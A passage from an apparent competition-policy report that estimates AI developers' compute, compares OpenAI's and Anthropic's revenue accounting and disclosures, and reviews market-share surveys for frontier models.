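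The evidence is much better for CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in AI chips. It disclosed having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and it reported its power capacity throughout 2025. Epoch's estimate of its fleet implies revenue of about $4.9 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

Epoch counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all the custom chips they design. This was reasonable through 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered Google's TPUs directly from Broadcom, so Google will no longer own every TPU.

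Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of that came from TPUs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, together held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

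Epoch AI wrote in an earlier post that the same five companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60%. Most of the difference is probably due to a mistake that Epoch AI (2026) found on April 15, 2026. Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for unnamed owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

The five companies' 71% of 20 million is 14.2 million, which is 68%, or about two-thirds, of the inflated total of 21 million. So the rise from two-thirds to 71% does not mean that the hyperscalers bought more chips between the two releases.

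Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total through official sales. That excludes Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the top of that range, China's share would more than double but would still be far below the hyperscalers'. Epoch also has no detailed breakdown of who owns about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Many of these owners are probably smaller cloud providers.

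A company's share of chip ownership can greatly overstate the computing power available to its AI lab. Google rents out many of its chips, including some to Anthropic, and uses others to choose advertisements. Meta has no cloud business, so other developers can't rent its chips. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, and may count a data center as wholly a technology company's even when outside investors own part of it.

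### Turning OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total computing capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into a number of chips.

The 1.9 GW could cover only servers and networking equipment, or it could also include cooling and everything else in the building. Technology companies usually quote the power for equipment alone, and Epoch gives that reading a 90% probability. If the figure covers the whole building, OpenAI's compute would be up to about 30% lower.

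Epoch then estimates which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling around then. On this assumption, by the end of 2025 Hoppers used roughly half the power and Blackwells the other half.

Each Hopper needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network, and counts as 1 H100e. Each Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. A simplified version of the calculation is:

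- 950 megawatts ÷ 1,453 watts ≈ 654,000 Hoppers, or 654,000 H100e
- 950 megawatts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 455,000 Blackwells, or 1.15 million H100e

The sum is about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's full model gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The median is probably slightly lower than the sum because the model also includes older chips that do less computation per watt.

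Power alone would understate growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year, but its capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

Epoch checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of December 2025. At about $1.70 an hour per H100e, that would pay for 1.64 million H100e around the clock. This is the median estimate from Epoch's spending model, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

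The agreement is reassuring, since a mistake about watts per chip would not affect a calculation based on dollars per hour. But some of it may be luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, almost a third more than the power method's 384,000.

Nvidia has also given a sign of how heavily OpenAI uses its chips. In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, it wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

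### The five developers compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 9, 2026) gave the following estimates for December 2025. They cover all the compute each developer used for research, training and running its models. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main basis for the estimate |
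|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its data centers and company filings |

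The intervals are too wide to settle much of the ranking. OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but DeepMind's interval contains the whole of OpenAI's. If each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind, nearly an 80% chance that DeepMind had more than Anthropic, and a little under a 70% chance that Anthropic had more than Meta's lab.

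OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. The same rough calculation puts its probability at about 90%, and Epoch calls it almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. SpaceXAI was very probably behind the top three, because its whole interval is below theirs. It was probably behind Meta's lab too, though those intervals overlap slightly. Epoch's documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median of 635,000, which doesn't change these rankings.

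The table is also almost a year old. By mid-2026, Epoch estimated that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available even after SpaceX rented one of its data centers to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's spending was growing very fast.

### Where the inputs are weak

Anthropic has not published its total capacity. Epoch AI's main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI used the memo to argue that it had a lead in computing, while both companies were moving toward stock market listings. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and it may not have known the true figure. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

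It then assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic also uses. This assumption affects the estimate less than the power figure does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%.

The reported spending does not fit the memo well. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, yet the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's compute were also 42% of OpenAI's estimated total, it would have about 730,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch's interval. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

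Evidence from Amazon's data centers supports the higher figure. By the end of the year, Anthropic probably had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e at two campuses built mainly for it, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. A total above 1 million is plausible, even if the memo is off by a fair amount.

Epoch has to estimate how Google divides its chips between DeepMind's models and other uses. By its estimate, Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Google's chief financial officer had said that around half of the company's machine learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch assumed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, or about 1.6 million H100e.

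The 35% and 57% are guesses, and the ranking depends on them. At the low ends of Epoch's ranges (20% and 40%), DeepMind would have about 1.0 million H100e, less than Anthropic's median. At the high ends (60% and 80%), it would have about 2.4 million and lead easily.

Google's accounts give some support for a large share. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI's research and development budget of $19 billion. DeepMind probably gets much more computing per dollar than OpenAI, because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. But the category also includes legal costs and salaries, so this evidence is inconclusive.

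Meta's figure has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of chips running, and Epoch assumes that its AI lab had a little over half of them. Meta used the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people saw on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch's range for the lab's share is 33% to 80%, and it calls the estimate "pretty rough". Meta had said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that spending included things other than AI.

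Installation delays also affect the estimates for Google, Meta and the total. A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be at a server maker or in a building waiting for electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, but only about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

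When sales are growing quickly, using one average delay for every chip can also make the estimate of working chips too low. If some chips go into service at once and others sit in storage for a year, the first group makes up most of the working fleet because recent sales are so large.

The last difficulty is how to count the compute a cloud provider uses to run a developer's model for the provider's own customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models this way, and Epoch leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for it or control it. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google runs its models for their customers, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total.

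This follows each company's accounting, but it makes the two totals hard to compare. Microsoft's compute for OpenAI's models may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would raise OpenAI's total to almost 2.2 million H100e, and Anthropic's compute would fall from 68% of OpenAI's to 55%. Leaving it out makes sense when comparing who could train the largest model, since OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, but it should be included when estimating how many customers OpenAI's models serve.

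### Checks from satellite images and company disclosures

Epoch AI also studies individual data centers, using satellite images and company statements. This method can show when a site was built and roughly how much computing power it holds, even if the owner discloses little. Epoch AI notes that the sites it tracks account for only a minority of the world's AI compute, so this data can help check the other estimates but can't replace them.

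Amazon provided the best test of this work. By the end of 2025, Epoch estimated that two of Amazon's campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, together held about 1 million Trainium2 chips. To estimate Amazon's total, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was at the two sites and what share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips went to Anthropic. In January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million chips.

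On February 5, Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. The error amounted to about 0.7 million H100e of computing power, or nearly 4% of the world total, but the earlier estimate had overstated the number of Amazon's own chips by almost 80%.

Epoch's satellite work was more accurate than its final estimate. If the two campuses held 1 million of Amazon's 1.4 million chips, their share was a little over 70%, near the top of the 42% to 77% that Epoch's ranges for its two guesses allowed. The error in the published estimate therefore probably came mostly from scaling up the campus counts to a total for Amazon, though the counts may also have been somewhat high.

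Epoch had raised its estimate for Google a few days before Amazon's disclosure. After consulting experts, it concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only about 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%. The increase in computing power is roughly a million H100e, or about a fifth of what Epoch now thinks Google owns. No disclosure from Google confirms the new figure, so Google's lead among chip owners is less certain than the size of its share suggests.

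SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its computing was concentrated in two large data centers near Memphis and its parent company, SpaceX, disclosed their capacity as it prepared to list its shares. SpaceX's May 2026 filing put the two sites at about 1.0 GW together. Partly from satellite evidence, Epoch concluded that the newer site still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026, so a later expansion probably did not belong in the December total. It gave a one-in-three chance that part of the expansion was already running.

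Finding a data center does not show whose models run in it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about countries, since customers can use many large systems remotely through the cloud. It also applies to companies: SpaceX rented the whole of the older Memphis site to Anthropic in May 2026, and the change would not have been visible from above.

### How concentrated compute is

The medians in the table are enough to calculate an HHI, or concentration index, for compute. The five developers together had about 6.13 million H100e. OpenAI had 28.4% of that, DeepMind 25.8%, Anthropic 19.4%, Meta's lab 16.3% and SpaceXAI 10.0%. The sum of the squares is:

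809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220

This is above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But the five developers accounted for only 38% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide. Their shares of that total were 10.9%, 9.9%, 7.4%, 6.2% and 3.8%. If every other user is tiny, the HHI is about 325, which would normally indicate a market with dozens of competitors.

The two results measure different things. The figure of 2,220 measures how evenly compute is divided among five companies, which were chosen in advance because they had the most. Five firms can never have an HHI below 2,000, so the decision to count five largely determined the result. Adding two more developers the size of SpaceXAI would lower the index to about 1,680, below the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that its coverage should in principle include leading Chinese developers, and that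 Epoch began with American ones because it knows them better.

The figure of 325 describes how the world's AI chips are spread across all uses, including choosing advertisements, generating images and steering cars. Most of the chips' users do not compete with OpenAI. The figure is also a minimum, because some of the other users are large. Google's and Meta's own businesses alone use millions of H100e. If only 12 million H100e were running, the figure would be as high as 580.

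By Epoch AI's estimates, the leading developers had not bought up most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. A new developer might still struggle to find compute, since cloud providers have promised much of the rest to other customers under long contracts. The five developers would be the most important parties to an agreement to limit the compute that goes into frontier models. But they would have controlled less than two-fifths of the world's running chips, and others could in principle have used the remainder to catch up.

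Neither number measures control of the supply, which depends on who owns the chips. Google owned about 25% of all AI compute, and the other four hyperscalers together owned 46%. Even if those four had equal shares of 11.5%, the HHI for owners would be about 1,150, more than three times the figure for users. OpenAI and Anthropic add almost nothing to it because they own almost no chips.

None of these figures is a share of sales. A developer can use a lot of compute for research and sell little, or serve many customers cheaply with a small model. Published HHIs for AI models are calculated from releases or usage, and they give different results again.

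The gap between 2,220 and 325 may also close. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. It worked through a simple case in which they start at 20% and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. If they split that 80% equally, their shares alone would contribute 3,200 points to the HHI for all AI compute.

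## Revenue and contracts in the accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and their partners

Competition authorities usually calculate market shares from revenue, which cannot be worked out from estimates of chips and computing power. For most of 2026, the revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic came from press statements, leaks and other companies' accounts. On October 26 Anthropic published the financial statements and contract terms that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its own filing in June but has not published it.

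### Counting a sale through a cloud partner

Both developers sell access to their models directly and through cloud providers. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that when a customer bought $1 of model use through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted only its 20-cent share as revenue (net reporting), while Anthropic counted the whole dollar (gross reporting). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, Anthropic then recorded the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost.

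US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service is the principal and records the full price, while one that arranges a sale for someone else is an agent and records only its fee. Signs of control include being responsible for delivery and setting the price. Anthropic considers itself the principal in its cloud sales, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

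OpenAI's and Anthropic's business models differ slightly, because Anthropic pays for the computing behind its partners' sales and OpenAI does not pay for Azure's. Epoch AI's compute estimates reflect this difference. Suppose a customer spends $100 through a cloud provider. A developer in Anthropic's position records $100 in revenue, and might then pay the provider $25 for making the sale and $50 for computing, which leaves $25. A developer in OpenAI's position records $20 and keeps nearly all of it. The first developer records five times as much revenue, but the two end up with similar amounts.

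Comparing one developer's net revenue with another's gross revenue can distort market shares. Suppose two developers each sell 20 directly and 10 through partners. One reports partner sales net, at 20 cents on the dollar, and records 20 + 2 = 22. The other reports them gross and records 30. Customers spend the same amount with each, but the first appears to have a market share of 22 ÷ 52, or 42%. The HHI rises only from 5,000 to about 5,120, so the error mostly affects which company looks larger.

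### What a run-rate measures

Most published revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are run-rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale recent sales up to a full year. The Decoder reported that both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12.

When sales are growing quickly, a company's run-rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. OpenAI's run-rate was about $21 billion, going by the combined total in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and its revenue was $13.1 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic therefore had 30% of the two companies' combined revenue by run-rate, but 26% by actual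 revenue. The run-rate is the better guide to who was winning customers at the end of the year, while annual revenue better reflects who had money coming in during it.

A run-rate also assumes that the last four weeks will repeat. This is a strong assumption for Anthropic, which earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. If a few large customers cut their usage, or a price cut took effect, the next month's figure would be different.

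Companies also decide when to announce a run-rate. Anthropic announced $14 billion in February 2026, more than $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May, each time alongside a funding round or a computing deal. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found no newer figure in the company's own announcements as of early September.

Anthropic's accounts later supported these statements. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or $46.2 billion at an annual rate, close to what it had announced in May. The announcements fairly measured recent sales, though they did not show revenue over a full year.

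### From an $8 billion gap to a $20 billion gap

In March 2026 press reports put OpenAI's run-rate at about $25 billion, and in early April Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion. Albergotti reported that OpenAI's figure would rise by up to $8 billion, to as much as $33 billion, if it counted partner sales gross, and concluded that Anthropic had probably not caught up yet.

By September the reported revenue figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cited a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that net reporting would lower its figure by only 6% to 10%. That would still leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead, so Axios reasoned that the accounting difference could not explain the whole gap.

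This was correct, but Axios had converted only Anthropic's figure. Later that month, several outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate was $70 billion, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) traced to OpenAI. On October 8, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the actual figure was $50 billion. OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue because investors wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's.

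The gross figure of $70 billion and the net figure of $50 billion described the same sales, so the $20 billion difference did not mean that customers had spent less than people thought. Comparing the gross figure with OpenAI's earlier net figure of $40 billion would have made revenue appear to jump by 75% in a few weeks, when growth on a consistent basis was about 25%.

The size of Anthropic's lead also depends on the direction of conversion. In October, OpenAI's gross figure was 1.4 times its net one. If the same ratio held when Anthropic's run-rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, OpenAI's gross run-rate would have been about $56 billion. Anthropic's lead would then have been about $9 billion, roughly half of what Axios calculated.

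A similar comparison is possible for September, using OpenAI's run-rate and four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter.

| Method | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Both gross | 70 | 68 | 51% |
| Both net | 50 | 61–64 | 44–45% |

Anthropic's figures here are averages for July to September, so its run-rate at the end of September was probably higher. Its net lead over OpenAI is therefore secure, but the gross figures are too close to tell which company was larger.

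Converting to gross revenue changes OpenAI's figure far more because its main partner has kept a much larger share of each sale. If OpenAI still received 20 cents of every dollar its partners collected, the $20 billion difference would mean that customers were paying those partners $25 billion a year, up from $10 billion by the same calculation in April. The newer figure is less certain because Microsoft's April agreement with OpenAI reportedly ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI for the OpenAI products it resells. If OpenAI received nothing from its partners, their sales would be $20 billion.

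An authority that wants to know how customers divide their spending among models should use gross revenue for both companies. Net revenue is a better guide to how much each developer has left to invest. Neither figure shows who the seller is on Azure. If Microsoft is the principal there, as OpenAI's accounting implies, much of the $20 billion arguably belongs in Microsoft's market share, and OpenAI's share falls back toward 42%. The CMA faced the same choice in the Inflection case and attributed ChatGPT to Microsoft.

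The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic cover only part of the market. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry had annualized revenue of $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most frontier model sales, and You and Bye found that no other company devoted to developing models had reached $1 billion a year in revenue. Google is the main gap in this evidence because it does not sell Gemini through a separate company with its own accounts.

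### Anthropic in other companies' accounts

Listed companies have to report investments and contracts that matter to their shareholders, even when the other party is private. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 documents that named Anthropic in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) database between January 1 and July 17, 2026. Anthropic wrote none of them. Most came from investment funds that held a stake, but some of the others were much more informative.

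For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in the value of its private investments, "primarily from our nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic". Anthropic's shares have no daily market price because the company is private, so Amazon raises the value it records for them when Anthropic sells similar shares to new investors at a higher price. Amazon reported a further increase of $50.5 billion for the second quarter on the same basis.

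These gains show what investors were willing to pay for Anthropic, but not how much it sold or whether it made a profit. They are not cash, and Anthropic's accounts contain a matching loss. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash change in the value of notes and other instruments that investors could turn into shares. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

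SpaceX's filings contained more information about competition. Cape Fear Advisors and AllMind found the same terms in the prospectus SpaceX published before it listed its shares in June. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centers, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. AllMind, which read the final version, added that either side could give notice only after an initial three months and that the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

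SEC staff had asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing the contract itself. The question became public in July because the SEC releases its correspondence with companies after a review. That correspondence can show outsiders which omissions a regulator noticed.

The SpaceX deal was visible because, at $15 billion a year, it equaled about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Google's contract with Anthropic was larger, but Google could include it in a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars without naming the customer. A large cloud provider can therefore hide a contract that would dominate a smaller supplier's accounts, and competition authorities worry most about the largest suppliers.

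Other suppliers disclosed their Anthropic deals differently. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt that financed chips for Anthropic. Its SEC filing identified the beneficiary only as "a customer", although its press release named Anthropic. The cloud provider CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings, so a search of filings alone would miss the deal.

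The same method works for OpenAI. The leaked 2025 accounts show that about 81% of its cost of revenue, and about half of its total costs of $34 billion, went to Microsoft. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, which is 80% of what OpenAI would earn in three months at its September run-rate. Some of that money buys research computing that OpenAI could postpone, rather than computing to serve customers. But a company that pays so much of its income to one supplier depends heavily on that supplier, whatever its contracts allow.

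### What the prospectus added about suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus is part of its Form S-1, the registration document for a public share sale. The company amended the form on November 2 to add third-quarter results, and its shares began trading later that month after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter.

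The filing tested much of what outsiders had pieced together.

| Subject | What was public before | What the filing and its amendment show |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through cloud providers | Press reports of gross counting | Anthropic counts them gross |
| Operating profit, second quarter | A reported profit that left out stock pay | $974 million with stock pay included |
| Amazon compute | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 |
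| Microsoft compute | $30 billion | At least $44.9 billion through 2033 |
| Google compute | $200 billion over five years | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI compute | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 |
| Google's stake | About 14%, with a 15% cap | A cap of 14.99% |
| Amazon's stake | Estimates in the mid-to-high teens | A cap of 12%, plus notes not yet turned into shares |

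Outsiders did best on subjects that a company had already announced or a court had made public. The Google compute figure came from press reports, and it is unclear whether the filing corrects it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the press and filing figures may cover different agreements. Anthropic also plans to pay suppliers, including Google, $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. It left that estimate out of its table of commitments.

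In June, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) described estimates of Amazon's stake that were too high if they referred to shares but may have been about right for its financial interest. That interest includes $6.2 billion of older notes that Amazon still holds because converting them to shares would have taken it over the cap.

Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's total commitments were much less accurate. In early September, AllMind added up the commitments in public announcements and SpaceX's prospectus and got about $225 billion, not counting Google, whose deals had no precise price. The amended filing put all commitments at $895.4 billion, about four times as much. Some of the difference came from deals that Anthropic signed or enlarged in between, but outsiders could not see most of its obligations.

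Readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagreed on the company's total commitments because Anthropic had left the totals in its table blank, so each writer had to decide what to include. When the first version came out, Rijo counted at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The headline *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a figure about twice as large, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

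The $895.4 billion includes obligations of very different strength. About $276 billion is the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon, Google and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that another $213.8 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met.

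Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI shows that a headline commitment can be misleading. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice then, it would owe about $9 billion for the notice period, at $3.1 billion a month.

At that monthly rate, SpaceXAI would receive about $37 billion a year. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the minimums for the three cloud providers come to about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads them evenly. Actual spending may well be higher. Still, a company that trains competing models is becoming one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, perhaps the largest, on a contract that either side can end with three months' notice. The short notice ties Anthropic less closely to SpaceXAI than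 to Amazon, but it also means SpaceXAI could take the capacity back for its own models, or threaten to, while replacements are scarce.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, largely because it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

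### Suppliers that are also investors

Under a March agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request through 2030 if it meets revenue targets and conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under its April agreement and offered a further $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity.

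Amazon's investment is therefore tied to the cloud contract, because the money arrives as Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centers grows. The FTC found signs of this link in the companies' internal documents, and Anthropic has stated it publicly. Amazon can also choose to recover its older notes by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. It is Anthropic's lender, shareholder, supplier and distributor, and can offset its claims in one role against those in another.

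Another supplier, Broadcom, leases equipment to Anthropic and offers to lend it the rent through notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes can reach $42 billion and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic can therefore postpone the cost while its debt to Broadcom grows.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", which limits what these investors can do with their shares. Zinner notes that Amazon and Google can each waive their own ownership caps. The suppliers' leverage comes mainly from the contracts, where the CMA and the FTC also found it.

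Amazon also depends on Anthropic. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of all the spending customers have promised Amazon's cloud business, so Amazon would find it costly to drive Anthropic away.

### What the prospectus added about customers

Before October, nearly everything outsiders knew about Anthropic concerned its suppliers and investors, because those companies file accounts. Anthropic's prospectus gave the first reliable information on who buys its models. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

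Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none exceeded 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter. Losing any one of them would hurt Anthropic, but it could survive, which it could not do if it lost one of its largest compute suppliers.

Customers can also leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own commitments. They had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch threatens Anthropic's margins if demand slows. The mismatch is encouraging for competition, because rivals can win most of Anthropic's business without waiting for contracts to expire.

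Few customers seemed to be leaving. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Spending may have grown because the models were better, or because businesses had built their work around them and would find it hard to switch, but revenue figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter sales. A company without strong rivals would have had less reason to cut prices, although falling costs and the hope of attracting more usage could also explain the cuts. Revenue growth also slowed, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) identified this as the first time a quarter had added fewer dollars than the one before.

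Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strictly enforcing its rules, including those on safety, could therefore cost a developer significant revenue, and some of those customers could move to a less strict rival.

These customer concentration figures do not show how much revenue comes through each cloud marketplace, which an authority studying distribution would need to know. Under gross accounting, if a hospital buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic treats the hospital as the customer. Amazon's marketplace could therefore account for far more than 10% of sales without Amazon counting as a 10% customer.

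The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic should show why the company considers itself the principal when its models are sold through another company's cloud. SpaceX's letters became public about a month after its shares began trading, so Anthropic's may appear around the end of 2026. They would be the first detailed account of who controls such sales of a frontier model.

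## Market shares from spending surveys, token counts and relationship data

Company accounts show Anthropic's sales and some of OpenAI's, but not what Google earns from Gemini. Researchers who want shares for the whole market therefore survey business buyers, track card payments, count website visits, or count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and AI developers charge for.

These methods differ even on which company leads. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and concluded that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find.

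### Surveys of business buyers

The latest edition of a widely cited survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2026* (2026), put business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion a year. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 55% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026).

The squares of those shares sum to 4,067 for 2026 and 2,770 for 2025. The other sellers could have added at most 25 points to the 2026 sum and 144 to the 2025 sum. By this measure, the market was already highly concentrated in 2025 and became much more so in 2026.

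观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US decision-makers for Menlo in September. They were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of Menlo's total. The survey did not cover consumers, and its US responses are of little use for judging buyers in Europe or Asia.

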